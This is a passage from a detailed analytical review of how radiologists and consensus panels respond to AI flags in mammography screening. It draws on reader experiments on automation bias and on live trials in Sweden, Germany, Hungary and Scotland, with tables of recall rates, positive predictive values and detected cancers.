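The Victorian team had to assume how often automation bias would lead arbitrators to follow a wrong AI, but experiments can measure how readers respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned standard categories of suspicion to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

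The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Wrong suggestions might therefore influence senior arbitrators less than ordinary readers, but would probably still influence them.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with real output from the Lunit system. On the 14 cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked around these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

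On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, whereas a simple theory of automation bias would predict a fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI and only two did with it, even though the software had marked three places, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers might have taken such low scores as reassurance. If so, showing an arbitrator a mark with a low score could make recall less likely than showing no mark.

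The fall of 32 percentage points applies only to cancers the AI misses, and the researchers deliberately included many of these (14 of 40). If an AI missed one in ten of a programme's cancers and readers reacted the same way, overall sensitivity would fall by about three percentage points, which would still be a substantial loss.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the first, readers move towards the AI's operating point, so one kind of error becomes more common and the other less common. In the second, they make more errors of every kind because they trust wrong suggestions. The Swedish results mostly fit the first form. So do the British ones, since readers recalled fewer women both when the AI missed a cancer and when it wrongly marked a healthy woman. A programme whose readers recall too many women might welcome such a shift, but the second form has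 no benefit.

In Milan, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI advice. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of these cases, and a visual explanation of the AI's output reduced this to about 17%, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*. This gives some support to the London researchers' proposal to show arbitrators more than a box, although the Milan study tested whether readers resisted wrong advice, and the London pairs had failed to accept correct advice. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, also warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a map of suspicious areas can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

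### Rejecting an AI that is right

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for undue distrust of AI, the opposite of automation bias. Mammography researchers have tested it less than automation bias. They usually give readers wrong advice and count how many follow it. To measure undue distrust, they would need to give readers correct advice that contradicts their opinion, attribute it to an AI in some cases and a colleague in others, and count how many refuse to change their minds.

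The Strasbourg experiment comes nearest to this, and its 13 dismissals hardly depended on whether readers knew the source.

Readers can also fail to use good advice even when they aren't hostile to it. In another part of the Japanese study, the junior readers reread the cases with the AI's output. The AI located lesions better than any of the ten human readers, yet its help did not significantly improve the juniors' sensitivity or specificity. Their average time per case fell from 2.20 to 1.04 minutes. They may have used the AI mainly to work faster, although seeing the cases for a second time could also explain the shorter times.

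### When to show the AI's result

If readers follow an AI too readily, showing its result later might help. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Nijmegen, tested a version of this idea. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, under three conditions: without AI, with all of Transpara 2.1's output shown immediately, or with a button they had to click to see its marks.

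The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy examination. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gommers counted the AI as wrong if it gave a cancer a score below 43 out of 100 or a healthy examination a score of 43 or more.

| Examinations | No AI | Marks on request | All output at once |
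|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (102) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AI wrong (48) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All (150) | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

The values in the second row are below 0.5, even without AI help, because these cancers were hard to see and the healthy examinations looked suspicious. The AI made the radiologists' ratings worse. Delaying the marks made almost no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, but seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request.

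However, the experiment delayed only part of the AI's opinion. Even in the on-request condition, the screen immediately showed whether the AI rated the whole examination as low, intermediate or elevated suspicion, so the radiologists knew its overall rating before they had formed their own opinion. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes Pesapane's advice that trainees reach their own reading before opening the AI's output.

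The London pairs looked at the mammograms before they received the AI's boxes. This order may keep arbitrators from following the AI too readily, but it could also make them more likely to wrongly dismiss its flags, because an arbitrator who has already decided that an image is normal has to change their mind to accept a flag.

Showing how confident the AI is might help with both errors. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch suggested giving a probability with each result, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the British example suggests a score can also reassure readers too much.

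### Why a high share of cancers matters

In most of these experiments, about a third to two thirds of the cases were cancers. In screening, usually fewer than 1% are, which changes how much readers should trust an AI's opinion.

In the Swedish study, 261 of the AI's 276 flags (95%) were on women with cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where six women per 1,000 have cancer, only about one flag in ten would be correct. The share of unflagged women who had cancer would also fall, from 24% in the study to about 0.2%. Readers in the experiment therefore had good reason to accept the AI's flags and to check its negative results carefully. In screening, it is reasonable to question most of its flags, so the low share of correct flags that second readers dismissed in Strasbourg is probably a poor guide to live screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, fewer than one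 in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged were recalled after consensus discussion.

A high share of cancers also makes readers more willing to recall in general. Without AI, radiologists in the Swedish study recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% when other radiologists had read the same examinations in screening. The original radiologists also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, so the share of cancers may not explain the whole difference. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a realistic share of cancers, the estimated recall rate was still 16.8% with a human first reader and 20.8% with the AI. This adjustment cannot undo the effect of the original mix of cases on the readers. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cancers as cancer becomes rarer.

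Arbitrators see cancer in a larger share of cases than ordinary readers do, because somebody has already flagged the cases. In the Norwegian programme, screening found cancer in 7.3% of the examinations sent to consensus and in 2.4% of the discordant ones. An experiment on arbitration could use a similar share, but it would need thousands of cases to include enough cancers. The London study, with 8,732 arbitrations, was large enough.

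The readers' decisions had no consequences for real women, as in the London study, and this limitation is harder to fix. If accountability reduces automation bias, as Dratsch suggests, readers in a clinic may check the AI more carefully. They may also recall more women than in an experiment because a missed cancer can be fatal, or fewer because their recall rates are monitored.

The experiments also contained far more AI errors than readers would normally see. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 British cases and 48 of the 150 Dutch ones, which gave readers reason to become wary of it. In daily screening, a reader could go through hundreds of the AI's negative results without learning of a mistake, and may gradually stop checking them.

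## The ScreenTrustCAD trial: consensus after a flag by AI or by a radiologist

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, recorded how radiologists responded to an AI's flags in live screening, where cancer was as rare as usual and decisions affected women's care. It ran from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported the main results in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*.

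Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI was Lunit INSIGHT MMG, version 1.1.6, which flagged every examination scoring above 53.4. The researchers had chosen this threshold using 6,625 older examinations, so that one radiologist and the AI together would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

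### What the panel knew

The panel saw the AI's score for every examination, including those the AI had not flagged. It also saw each suspicious area outlined, with its own score. The London pairs, by contrast, saw boxes without scores. The panel could also consult the woman's medical history, which was not available to the AI.

Dembrower and colleagues do not state in their methods whether the panel saw who had flagged an examination. In their discussion, however, they describe panel members as knowing when two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. The panel could also have inferred much of this from the score, because an examination scoring below 53.4 could reach consensus only if a radiologist had flagged it.

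The panel consisted of whichever two radiologists were available, so it sometimes included an original reader. If the hospital had drawn the two at random from its 11 breast radiologists, at least one original reader would have sat on about a third of the panels. When only the AI had flagged an examination, any original reader on the panel had already judged it normal.

### Detection and recall in the trial

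Because all three readers assessed every woman, the researchers could work out what would have happened if only some of the flags had counted.

| Readers whose flags count | Examinations sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
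| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have sent 21% more examinations to consensus, but the panel would have recalled 73 fewer women and found 11 more cancers. Detection would have risen by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), which met the researchers' criterion that it fall by no more than 15%.

The AI found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Eleven were invasive, and five were larger than 2 cm or had reached a lymph node (calculated from the published totals). One of the 19 was in a 55-year-old woman whose examination scored 73, and who had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node. Another was a 6 mm tumour in a 49-year-old woman whose examination scored 54, so the AI would not have flagged it at a slightly higher operating point.

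All rows of the table use the same consensus decisions, which the panel made with more information than it would have had under most of these arrangements. With only one radiologist and the AI, the panel would have weighed a lone AI flag against one negative opinion instead of two. Dembrower and colleagues think that the second negative opinion made panels more likely to dismiss these flags, and that the trial therefore underestimated what the AI could detect. The first row isn't quite ordinary double reading either, because the panel could see the AI's scores when it discussed the radiologists' flags.

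The hospital has since adopted the arrangement in the second row, with one radiologist and the AI reading its screening mammograms since June 2023 (Karolinska Institutet, 2023). Lunit announced a comparison of nine months in 2018 and 2019 with nine months in 2023 and 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). The recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and PPV rose from 16.9% to 22.1%. The AI also led to more flagged examinations, as AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reported, so radiologists must have dismissed a larger share of them in consensus discussions.

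These results agree with the trial, but the two periods are more than four years apart, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The announcement's false-positive rate before AI, 89.6%, also looks wrong, because a PPV of 16.9% means that 83.1% of recalled women had no cancer.

### Recalls and cancers by who flagged

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) sorted the flagged examinations of 54,991 of the women into five groups. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

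| Who flagged | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Consensus recall rate | Cancers detected | PPV | Cancers per flagged examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
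| All three | 484 | 400 | 82.6% | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3% |

The panel recalled women flagged only by one radiologist about three times as often as women flagged only by AI, but women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The difference was smaller for invasive cancer alone, at 13% after an AI flag and 3.07% after a radiologist's, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

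The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, while the total in the paper's abstract is 1,348. This difference of five is too small to affect any of the comparisons. The later analysis has 590 fewer women, 513 fewer flagged examinations and 34 fewer cancers than the earlier one, a larger discrepancy that the abstract does not explain.

Subtracting one set of counts from the other suggests that a radiologist had flagged about 501 of the 513 missing examinations, including all 34 with cancer. Perhaps these women had reported a lump, which might lead a radiologist to flag the examination whatever the image showed, but this is a guess. In the full 2023 data, the PPV was 2.7% when only radiologists had flagged the examination and 22% when only the AI had, so the missing women's absence does not explain the difference.

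The PPV of 2.5% for two radiologists covers only examinations that both radiologists flagged and the AI did not. It therefore excludes 137 of the 146 cancers that both radiologists flagged, because the AI flagged those too. Among all women whom both radiologists flagged, with or without the AI, the PPV was 19%.

### Why a higher PPV does not prove distrust

A panel can raise its PPV by recalling fewer women, provided that it keeps the most suspicious ones. If the panel had recalled 14.2% of the AI's lone flags, as it did with a lone radiologist's, it would have recalled 267 women instead of 86. If none of the extra 181 had cancer, the PPV would have been 7.1%, about twice the 3.4% for a lone radiologist's flags. The panel's greater strictness with the AI's flags could therefore account for most, but not all, of the difference in PPV.

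Cancers per flagged examination is a fairer measure because it also counts the women dismissed at consensus. On this measure, the rate for AI flags is twice the rate for radiologist flags (1.0% against 0.5%), rather than six times. The two groups together contain only 28 cancers, and a simple binomial calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

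This measure is also biased, but in the other direction, because a strict panel may dismiss women who have cancer, and those cancers do not count as detected. The AI's 1.0% may therefore be a larger underestimate than the radiologists' 0.5%. Together, the two measures make it unlikely that flags raised only by the AI were worse than those raised only by a radiologist.

The panel may still have treated the AI fairly. In a simplified example, a hypothetical panel recalls every woman whose risk of cancer it correctly puts at 3% or more, regardless of who flagged her. Radiologists flag 1,000 women, of whom 100 have an ambiguous finding with a 3% risk and the rest have something plainly harmless. The AI flags another 1,000, of whom 40 have a sign with a 20% risk and the rest have nothing.

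| Who flagged | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers detected | PPV | Cancers per flagged examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| AI | 1,000 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.8% |

As in Stockholm, the imaginary panel recalls fewer of the examinations flagged by AI than of those flagged by a radiologist, but the AI's flags lead to a much higher PPV and more cancers per flagged examination. The results differ even though the panel applies the same standard to both groups, because the AI's flags include some strong signs and not many borderline ones.

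Showing that the real panel held the AI to a stricter standard would require evidence that, among the women it only just decided not to recall, those flagged by the AI had a higher risk of cancer than those flagged by a radiologist. The PPV doesn't provide this evidence because it covers only the women the panel recalled.

### How much weight the AI's flag carried

The panel took the AI's flags into account. When one radiologist had flagged an examination, an additional flag from the AI raised the consensus recall rate from 14.2% to 38.6%. When both radiologists had flagged it, an AI flag raised the rate from 57.2% to 82.6%. The increase was about 25 percentage points in each case, compared with about 43 points for a flag from a second radiologist, whether or not the AI had flagged the examination.

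The panel recalled fewer women flagged by the AI and one radiologist than women flagged by two radiologists, but found more cancers among them. Cancer was found in 0.5% of examinations flagged by one radiologist alone, 1.4% of those flagged by two radiologists, and 9.7% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist. The panel recalled 360 of the 629 women flagged by two radiologists and found nine cancers, or one for every 40 recalls. It recalled 244 of the 632 flagged by the AI and one radiologist and found 61, or one for every four.

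Undetected cancers are unlikely to explain this. For the two groups to have the same number of cancers per flagged examination, about 52 of the 269 women whom the panel dismissed after two radiologists flagged them, or nearly one in five, would need to have had an undetected cancer. The panel had considered these women less suspicious than the 360 it recalled.

Grouping the examinations by whether people, the AI or both had flagged them shows where most of the unnecessary recalls came from.

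| Who flagged | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Consensus recall rate | Cancers detected | PPV | Cancers per flagged examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 2,487 | 623 | 25.1% | 18 | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,116 | 644 | 57.7% | 198 | 30.7% | 17.7% |

Recalls of women flagged by radiologists but not by the AI made up 46% of all recalls but yielded only 8% of the cancers. If the panel had dismissed all of these flags, it would have avoided 605 false recalls and missed 18 cancers, or about 34 false recalls avoided per cancer missed. This ratio is between those calculated for the two cutoffs of the Norwegian tie-break rule (28 and 46).

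The calculation rests on women who had further tests, so it gives firmer evidence than the trial can offer about the AI flags that the panel dismissed. A programme might still reasonably refuse to give up detecting 18 cancers. The panel could see that the AI's score was below the operating point in all 623 cases. If it gave the AI too little weight, the clearest harm was unnecessary recalls, the opposite of what coverage of the trial usually emphasises.

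### The women whom nobody tested

The panel dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 examinations that only the AI had flagged. Those 1,800 women returned to routine screening without an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, so the trial recorded no cancer among them. It also recorded none among the 1,595 women dismissed after a flag from only one radiologist.

This follows from the trial's design, in which only women with a positive screening result have further tests. Such a trial can compare how many cancers different readers detect but cannot measure how many they miss. The main outcome in ScreenTrustCAD was cancer diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. A tumour that the AI marked and the panel dismissed would therefore count as a false alarm, even if the woman found a lump in the same place a year later.

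Longer follow-up can considerably change an AI's measured accuracy. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a retrospective Dutch study of 42,100 women by van Winkel and colleagues. Of the cancers that an AI correctly flagged, 9.9% were interval cancers and another 11.7% were later cancers, so more than a fifth of its correct flags would have looked wrong at first. For double reading by radiologists, the shares were 1.3% and 1.7%. In a British study of 306,839 mammograms, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the AI flagged 41.2% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer.

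However, most high AI scores are false alarms even after years of follow-up. A Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, drew on 129,385 examinations, with 947 cancers detected at screening or in the interval after it. The top 5% of AI scores would cover about 6,470 examinations, so even if all 947 cancers had been among them, 85% would have had no cancer detected in either period. The researchers selected high-scoring examinations that both radiologists had called normal and that two more screening rounds had confirmed as free of cancer. No published study has checked the AI flags dismissed in Stockholm in this way.

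The earlier Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 1,800 Stockholm women might have had cancer. In Norway, interval cancers followed about 12 of every 1,000 examinations that consensus meetings had dismissed despite the top AI score. At that rate, about 22 of the Stockholm women would have had an interval cancer. In the Norwegian review of AI marks, radiologists could recognise a correctly marked tumour in only about a fifth of high-scoring interval cancers, even in hindsight. A Stockholm panel might therefore have recognised about five of the cancers.

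This estimate could be too high or too low. A radiologist had flagged every dismissed examination in Norway, while two radiologists had found nothing in the Stockholm ones, which should make the risk lower in Stockholm. But the Stockholm AI was more selective, flagging 5.7% of examinations, while the Norwegian top score covered about 10%, and this should make the risk higher. The estimate also leaves out cancers found in the next screening round.

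MRI offers a quicker check than waiting for symptoms. In a separate Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, researchers used a different AI tool to select women with negative mammograms but AI scores in the top 6.9%. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how they randomly assigned consenting women to an MRI scan or no scan. Hall (2026) reported in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common in the MRI group. High scores can therefore identify women who benefit from another test. But MRI can show tumours that are invisible on a mammogram, so the trial can't be used to judge whether a consensus panel could have recognised them.

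Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women in ScreenTrustCAD for 23 months, including tracking interval cancers that a reader had flagged and the panel had dismissed. The last women screened reached 23 months in May 2024. In March 2025, AuntMinnie reported that the analysis was still to come, and no results appear to have been published since. A copy of the trial's registration (*Artificial Intelligence in Large-scale Breast Cancer Screening*, Karolinska University Hospital) lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

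When the results arrive, they could show whether cancer followed more often after the panel dismissed an AI's flag than after it dismissed a radiologist's. To make that comparison useful, someone would also have to check whether the later tumour was where the AI had drawn its outline and whether it was visible at the time of screening. The results won't show which combination of readers leads to the fewest interval cancers, because every woman went through the same process.

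### Missed through distrust, or rightly filtered

Dembrower and colleagues interpret their 2025 results as "differential reliance" on advice from an AI and from a fellow radiologist, which may weaken the benefit of AI in screening. Lunit's *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025) went further and called it a "trust gap". Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reported that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's. That number is the ratio of the two consensus recall rates, and it would measure trust only if the examinations flagged by AI and those flagged by a radiologist had looked equally suspicious.

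Cases flagged only by AI probably looked less suspicious to the panel than cases flagged by a single radiologist. When only AI flags an examination, two radiologists have independently seen nothing wrong, whereas a lone radiologist's flag means that at least one person has seen something. A panel of radiologists is likely to see what other radiologists see, even if nobody tells it who flagged the case. The researchers acknowledge that the signs in the AI's cases may have been less obvious to a radiologist.

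Two radiologists' negative opinions are also legitimate evidence, and a panel may be right to give them weight. It can give them too much, because both readers may have overlooked the same faint sign. The panel's job is then to look at the area the AI outlined and judge it afresh. The AI outlined the right area in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged. This compares well with the London study, but the panel's choices may explain the perfect record. If the AI outlined the wrong area on a woman's mammogram, the panel would have had little reason to recall her, and her cancer would not be among the 19.

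Other studies give only limited support to the idea that distrust is the main cause. In Strasbourg, second readers dismissed correct AI flags about as often whether or not they knew the source. In London, pairs of arbitrators dismissed future cancers nearly as often when only a human reader had flagged them as when the AI had.

The panel was therefore probably right not to recall most of the 1,800 women. Even if 50 of them had a cancer that further tests could have found, more than twice the estimate based on Norwegian data, the panel would have been right about 97% of the women. It could still have been wrong about the cases that mattered most, since 50 missed cancers would far outnumber the 19 it found. But under a general instruction to trust the AI more, the panel would also recall the other 1,750 women.

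## Consensus meetings with AI in other live screening studies

ScreenTrustCAD tested one AI product at one threshold in one hospital. A German study with nearly the same design can be used to check whether another panel treated an AI's flags the same way.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Thomas Lehnen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that enrolled 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and without AI, and the AI software Transpara 1.7.3 also scored it. An examination went to consensus if either radiologist put it in category 4 or 5 of BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, or if the software gave it the top score of 10. The two original readers and a programme director then decided whether to recall the woman, and they could see the software's result. When only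 the AI had flagged an examination, two of the three panel members had therefore already judged it normal.

### What the German panel did with the AI's flags

The AI's flags raised the number of examinations at consensus from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838 and detected cancers from 105 to 115. The paper gives totals for the two radiologists, for the AI and for all three together. The first three rows of the table are differences between these totals.

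| Who flagged | Examinations at consensus | Women recalled | Consensus recall rate | Cancers detected | PPV | Cancers per flagged examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 | 17.3% | 10 | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 | 39.8% | 13 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 | 76.0% | 92 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| All flagged | 2,264 | 838 | 37.0% | 115 | 13.7% | 5.1% |

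Lehnen and colleagues counted one of the 13 cancers in the second row as missed by the AI even though the software had given that examination a 10. The score was for a finding in the other breast.

As in Stockholm, the panel recalled a smaller share of the examinations flagged only by the AI than of those flagged only by radiologists, the women recalled after an AI-only flag were more likely to have cancer, and most cancers were in examinations that both the AI and a radiologist had flagged. However, the difference in PPV between the AI-only and radiologist-only groups is based on 23 cancers and could be due to chance.

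The German panel was much more willing to act on the AI's flags. It recalled 17.3% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 4.6% in Stockholm, and the PPV was correspondingly lower, at 6.7% compared with 22%. Cancers per flagged examination were the same for the AI and the radiologists. The German panel also recalled more of the women whom only radiologists had flagged, 39.8% compared with 25.1% in Stockholm, but this gap was smaller. Its recall rate was about 1.6 times Stockholm's for radiologist-only flags and nearly four times Stockholm's for AI-only flags.

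If the Stockholm panel had missed many cancers by dismissing so many AI flags, the German panel, which recalled nearly four times the share, should have found clearly more cancers per flag. It found 1.2 per 100 AI flags, against 1.0 in Stockholm. This is weak evidence that most of the flags dismissed in Stockholm were harmless, because the German rate is based on only ten cancers and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 per 100. The German software also flagged a larger share of examinations (8.0% against 5.7%), which would tend to lower the number of cancers per flag, but cancer was more common among the German women, which would tend to raise it.

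Nine of the ten cancers found through the extra recalls were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. None of the ten had spread to the lymph nodes. Four were purely lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. In one 69-year-old woman, the software marked a mass and scored that spot 64 out of 100. The panel instead described the finding as a tissue distortion and recalled her. She had an invasive lobular cancer that neither radiologist had flagged. The researchers acknowledge that some cancers of this slow-growing type might never have caused harm.

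### Recalling women whom the AI had not flagged

The panel also had to decide on 1,041 examinations that a radiologist had flagged but the AI had not. Dismissing all of them would have avoided 401 false recalls and missed 13 cancers, or about 31 false recalls avoided per cancer missed. The same calculation for Stockholm gave 34.

The 13 cancers are an argument against such a rule. A ratio of false recalls to missed cancers counts slow-growing and aggressive cancers equally, but four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type that does not respond to hormone treatment. One of the four was in a 65-year-old woman. The software gave her examination a very low score and only one of the two radiologists flagged it, but she was recalled and treated.

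As in Stockholm, the panel also saw the software's result for the radiologists' flags, so 689 only approximates the number of recalls those flags would have produced without AI. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that the score may have biased these decisions, and that learning the AI's results at every meeting may have influenced the radiologists' later readings. Follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, so nobody knows how many of the 712 women dismissed after only the AI flagged them had a tumour.

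If the AI had replaced one radiologist instead of joining two, an average pairing would have sent 1,848 examinations to consensus, 32% more than two radiologists did, and would have led to 704 recalls and 110 detected cancers. In Stockholm, the equivalent arrangement sent 21% more examinations to consensus and slightly reduced recalls. The results probably differ partly because the German panel was more willing to recall women after an AI flag.

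The researchers also looked for a better rule for sending examinations to the panel. They found no cancer among those that scored 10 only because of calcifications with a local score below 75. They suggest leaving these out and adding examinations that scored 9 because of a possible mass. They present the omissions as a way to offset the added work, but by their own count the AI's flags would rise from 1,223 to 1,759. The AI would then flag five more of the known cancers, all of which a radiologist had already flagged. The change would help the programme only if the added examinations also contained cancers that both radiologists had missed.

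### Separate reviews for AI flags in Hungary and Scotland

A screening service can also keep AI out of ordinary arbitration. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe such a service at four Hungarian sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles their disagreements, all without AI. If they decide not to recall the woman but the software, Mia 2.0, has flagged her examination, another arbitrator reviews the images with the AI's suspicious areas marked, knowing that colleagues have already cleared her.

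The service tried the procedure in 2021 and put it into routine use in July 2022. The table leaves out a first pilot at one site because the extended pilot includes the same women.

| Period | Women screened | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Share of reviewed flags recalled | Cancers detected | PPV | Cancers per flagged examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended pilot, 2021 | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 2.1% | 13 | 59% | 1.3% |
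| Routine use, July 2022 to January 2023 | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 4.0% | 11 | 23% | 0.9% |

The figures for routine use are very close to Stockholm's for lone AI flags (4.6% recalled, a PPV of 22% and cancer in 1.0% of flagged examinations). The software, the country and the reviewing procedure all differed, but in both cases people had found nothing to act on before the AI's flag came up for review. This was also true in the German study, where the panel recalled 17.3%, so earlier negative opinions do not by themselves produce a low recall rate.

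In Hungary, the share of flagged examinations that led to recall nearly doubled between the pilot and routine use, but the number of cancers found per flagged examination did not rise. In the pilot, three arbitrators read every flagged examination, and one of them made the final decision after considering all three opinions, whereas in routine use a single arbitrator decided. Women in the pilot had also already been told their results were normal, which may have made arbitrators reluctant to recall them. Before routine use began, the service raised the AI's threshold to reduce the number of reviews, so the remaining flagged cases should have been more suspicious on average.

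In the small first pilot by Ng and colleagues, one senior radiologist recalled six women, and all six had cancer. In routine use, 37 of the 48 recalled women did not have cancer. Ng and colleagues write that their results demonstrate the possibility of finding more cancers without any additional false-positive recalls, but this happened only in the first pilot.

The Hungarian data give some guidance on which flags are worth reviewing. Every examination flagged at the software's stricter setting is also flagged at the setting in use, so the researchers could count exactly how many reviews the stricter setting would have prompted. Over both periods in the table, it would have prompted 731 reviews, leading to 38 recalls and 21 detected cancers. The other 1,479 reviews led to 32 recalls and three detected cancers. That is about 35 reviews per cancer found in the first group and nearly 500 in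 the second. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so some of the women who were not recalled after review in either group may have had cancer.

The AI's contribution is easier to isolate here than in Stockholm, because the human decision was complete before the AI's result had any effect. But the cancers were found by the AI together with an additional, very experienced reader. The extra arbitrators read about 25,000 mammograms a year, roughly twice as many as the other readers. To measure how much the AI's marks helped, the researchers would need to give these arbitrators some of the flagged examinations without marks. They also do not report how many of the 529 ordinary arbitrations in the second period ended in recall, so it is not possible to compare how arbitrators handled AI flags with how they handled disagreements between colleagues.

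The GEMINI evaluation, which covered screening in the Grampian region of Scotland in 2023, likewise added a review by senior readers when the AI flagged an examination but human readers had decided against recall. In both services the review can only add recalls, so neither can show whether a low AI score leads arbitrators to dismiss a colleague's flag.

### When readers see the AI before the meeting

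In the largest live studies, radiologists see the AI's output while they read, before anyone decides whether to hold a consensus meeting. PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, included 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found that AI-supported reading detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, at a similar recall rate.

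The software, made by Vara, tags more than half of all examinations as normal in the worklist. If a radiologist interprets one of the most suspicious 1.5% as normal, the software shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist can accept or reject. As elsewhere in German screening, examinations that either radiologist flags go to a consensus conference. It is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the radiologists at the conference see the AI's tags and alerts.

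Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group consists of examinations for which at least one of the two radiologists used it. The table divides the consensus conferences by the AI's tag. The software also tagged examinations in the control group but did not show those tags to the radiologists. The rows for untagged examinations are calculated by subtraction.

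| AI tag | Group | Examinations at consensus | Women recalled | Consensus recall rate | Cancers detected | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI | 8,032 | 1,905 | 23.7% | 20 | 1.0% |
| Normal | Control | 5,454 | 1,162 | 21.3% | 25 | 2.2% |
| Not normal | AI | 24,309 | 9,698 | 39.9% | 1,659 | 17.1% |
| Not normal | Control | 16,542 | 6,565 | 39.7% | 1,177 | 17.9% |

Conferences recalled almost the same share in the two groups. The share was slightly higher in the first row than in the second, whereas it should have been lower if a normal tag had reassured the conference members. But the two rows may contain different kinds of cases. In many first-row examinations, a reader had seen the tag and flagged the woman anyway, presumably because the finding looked convincing.

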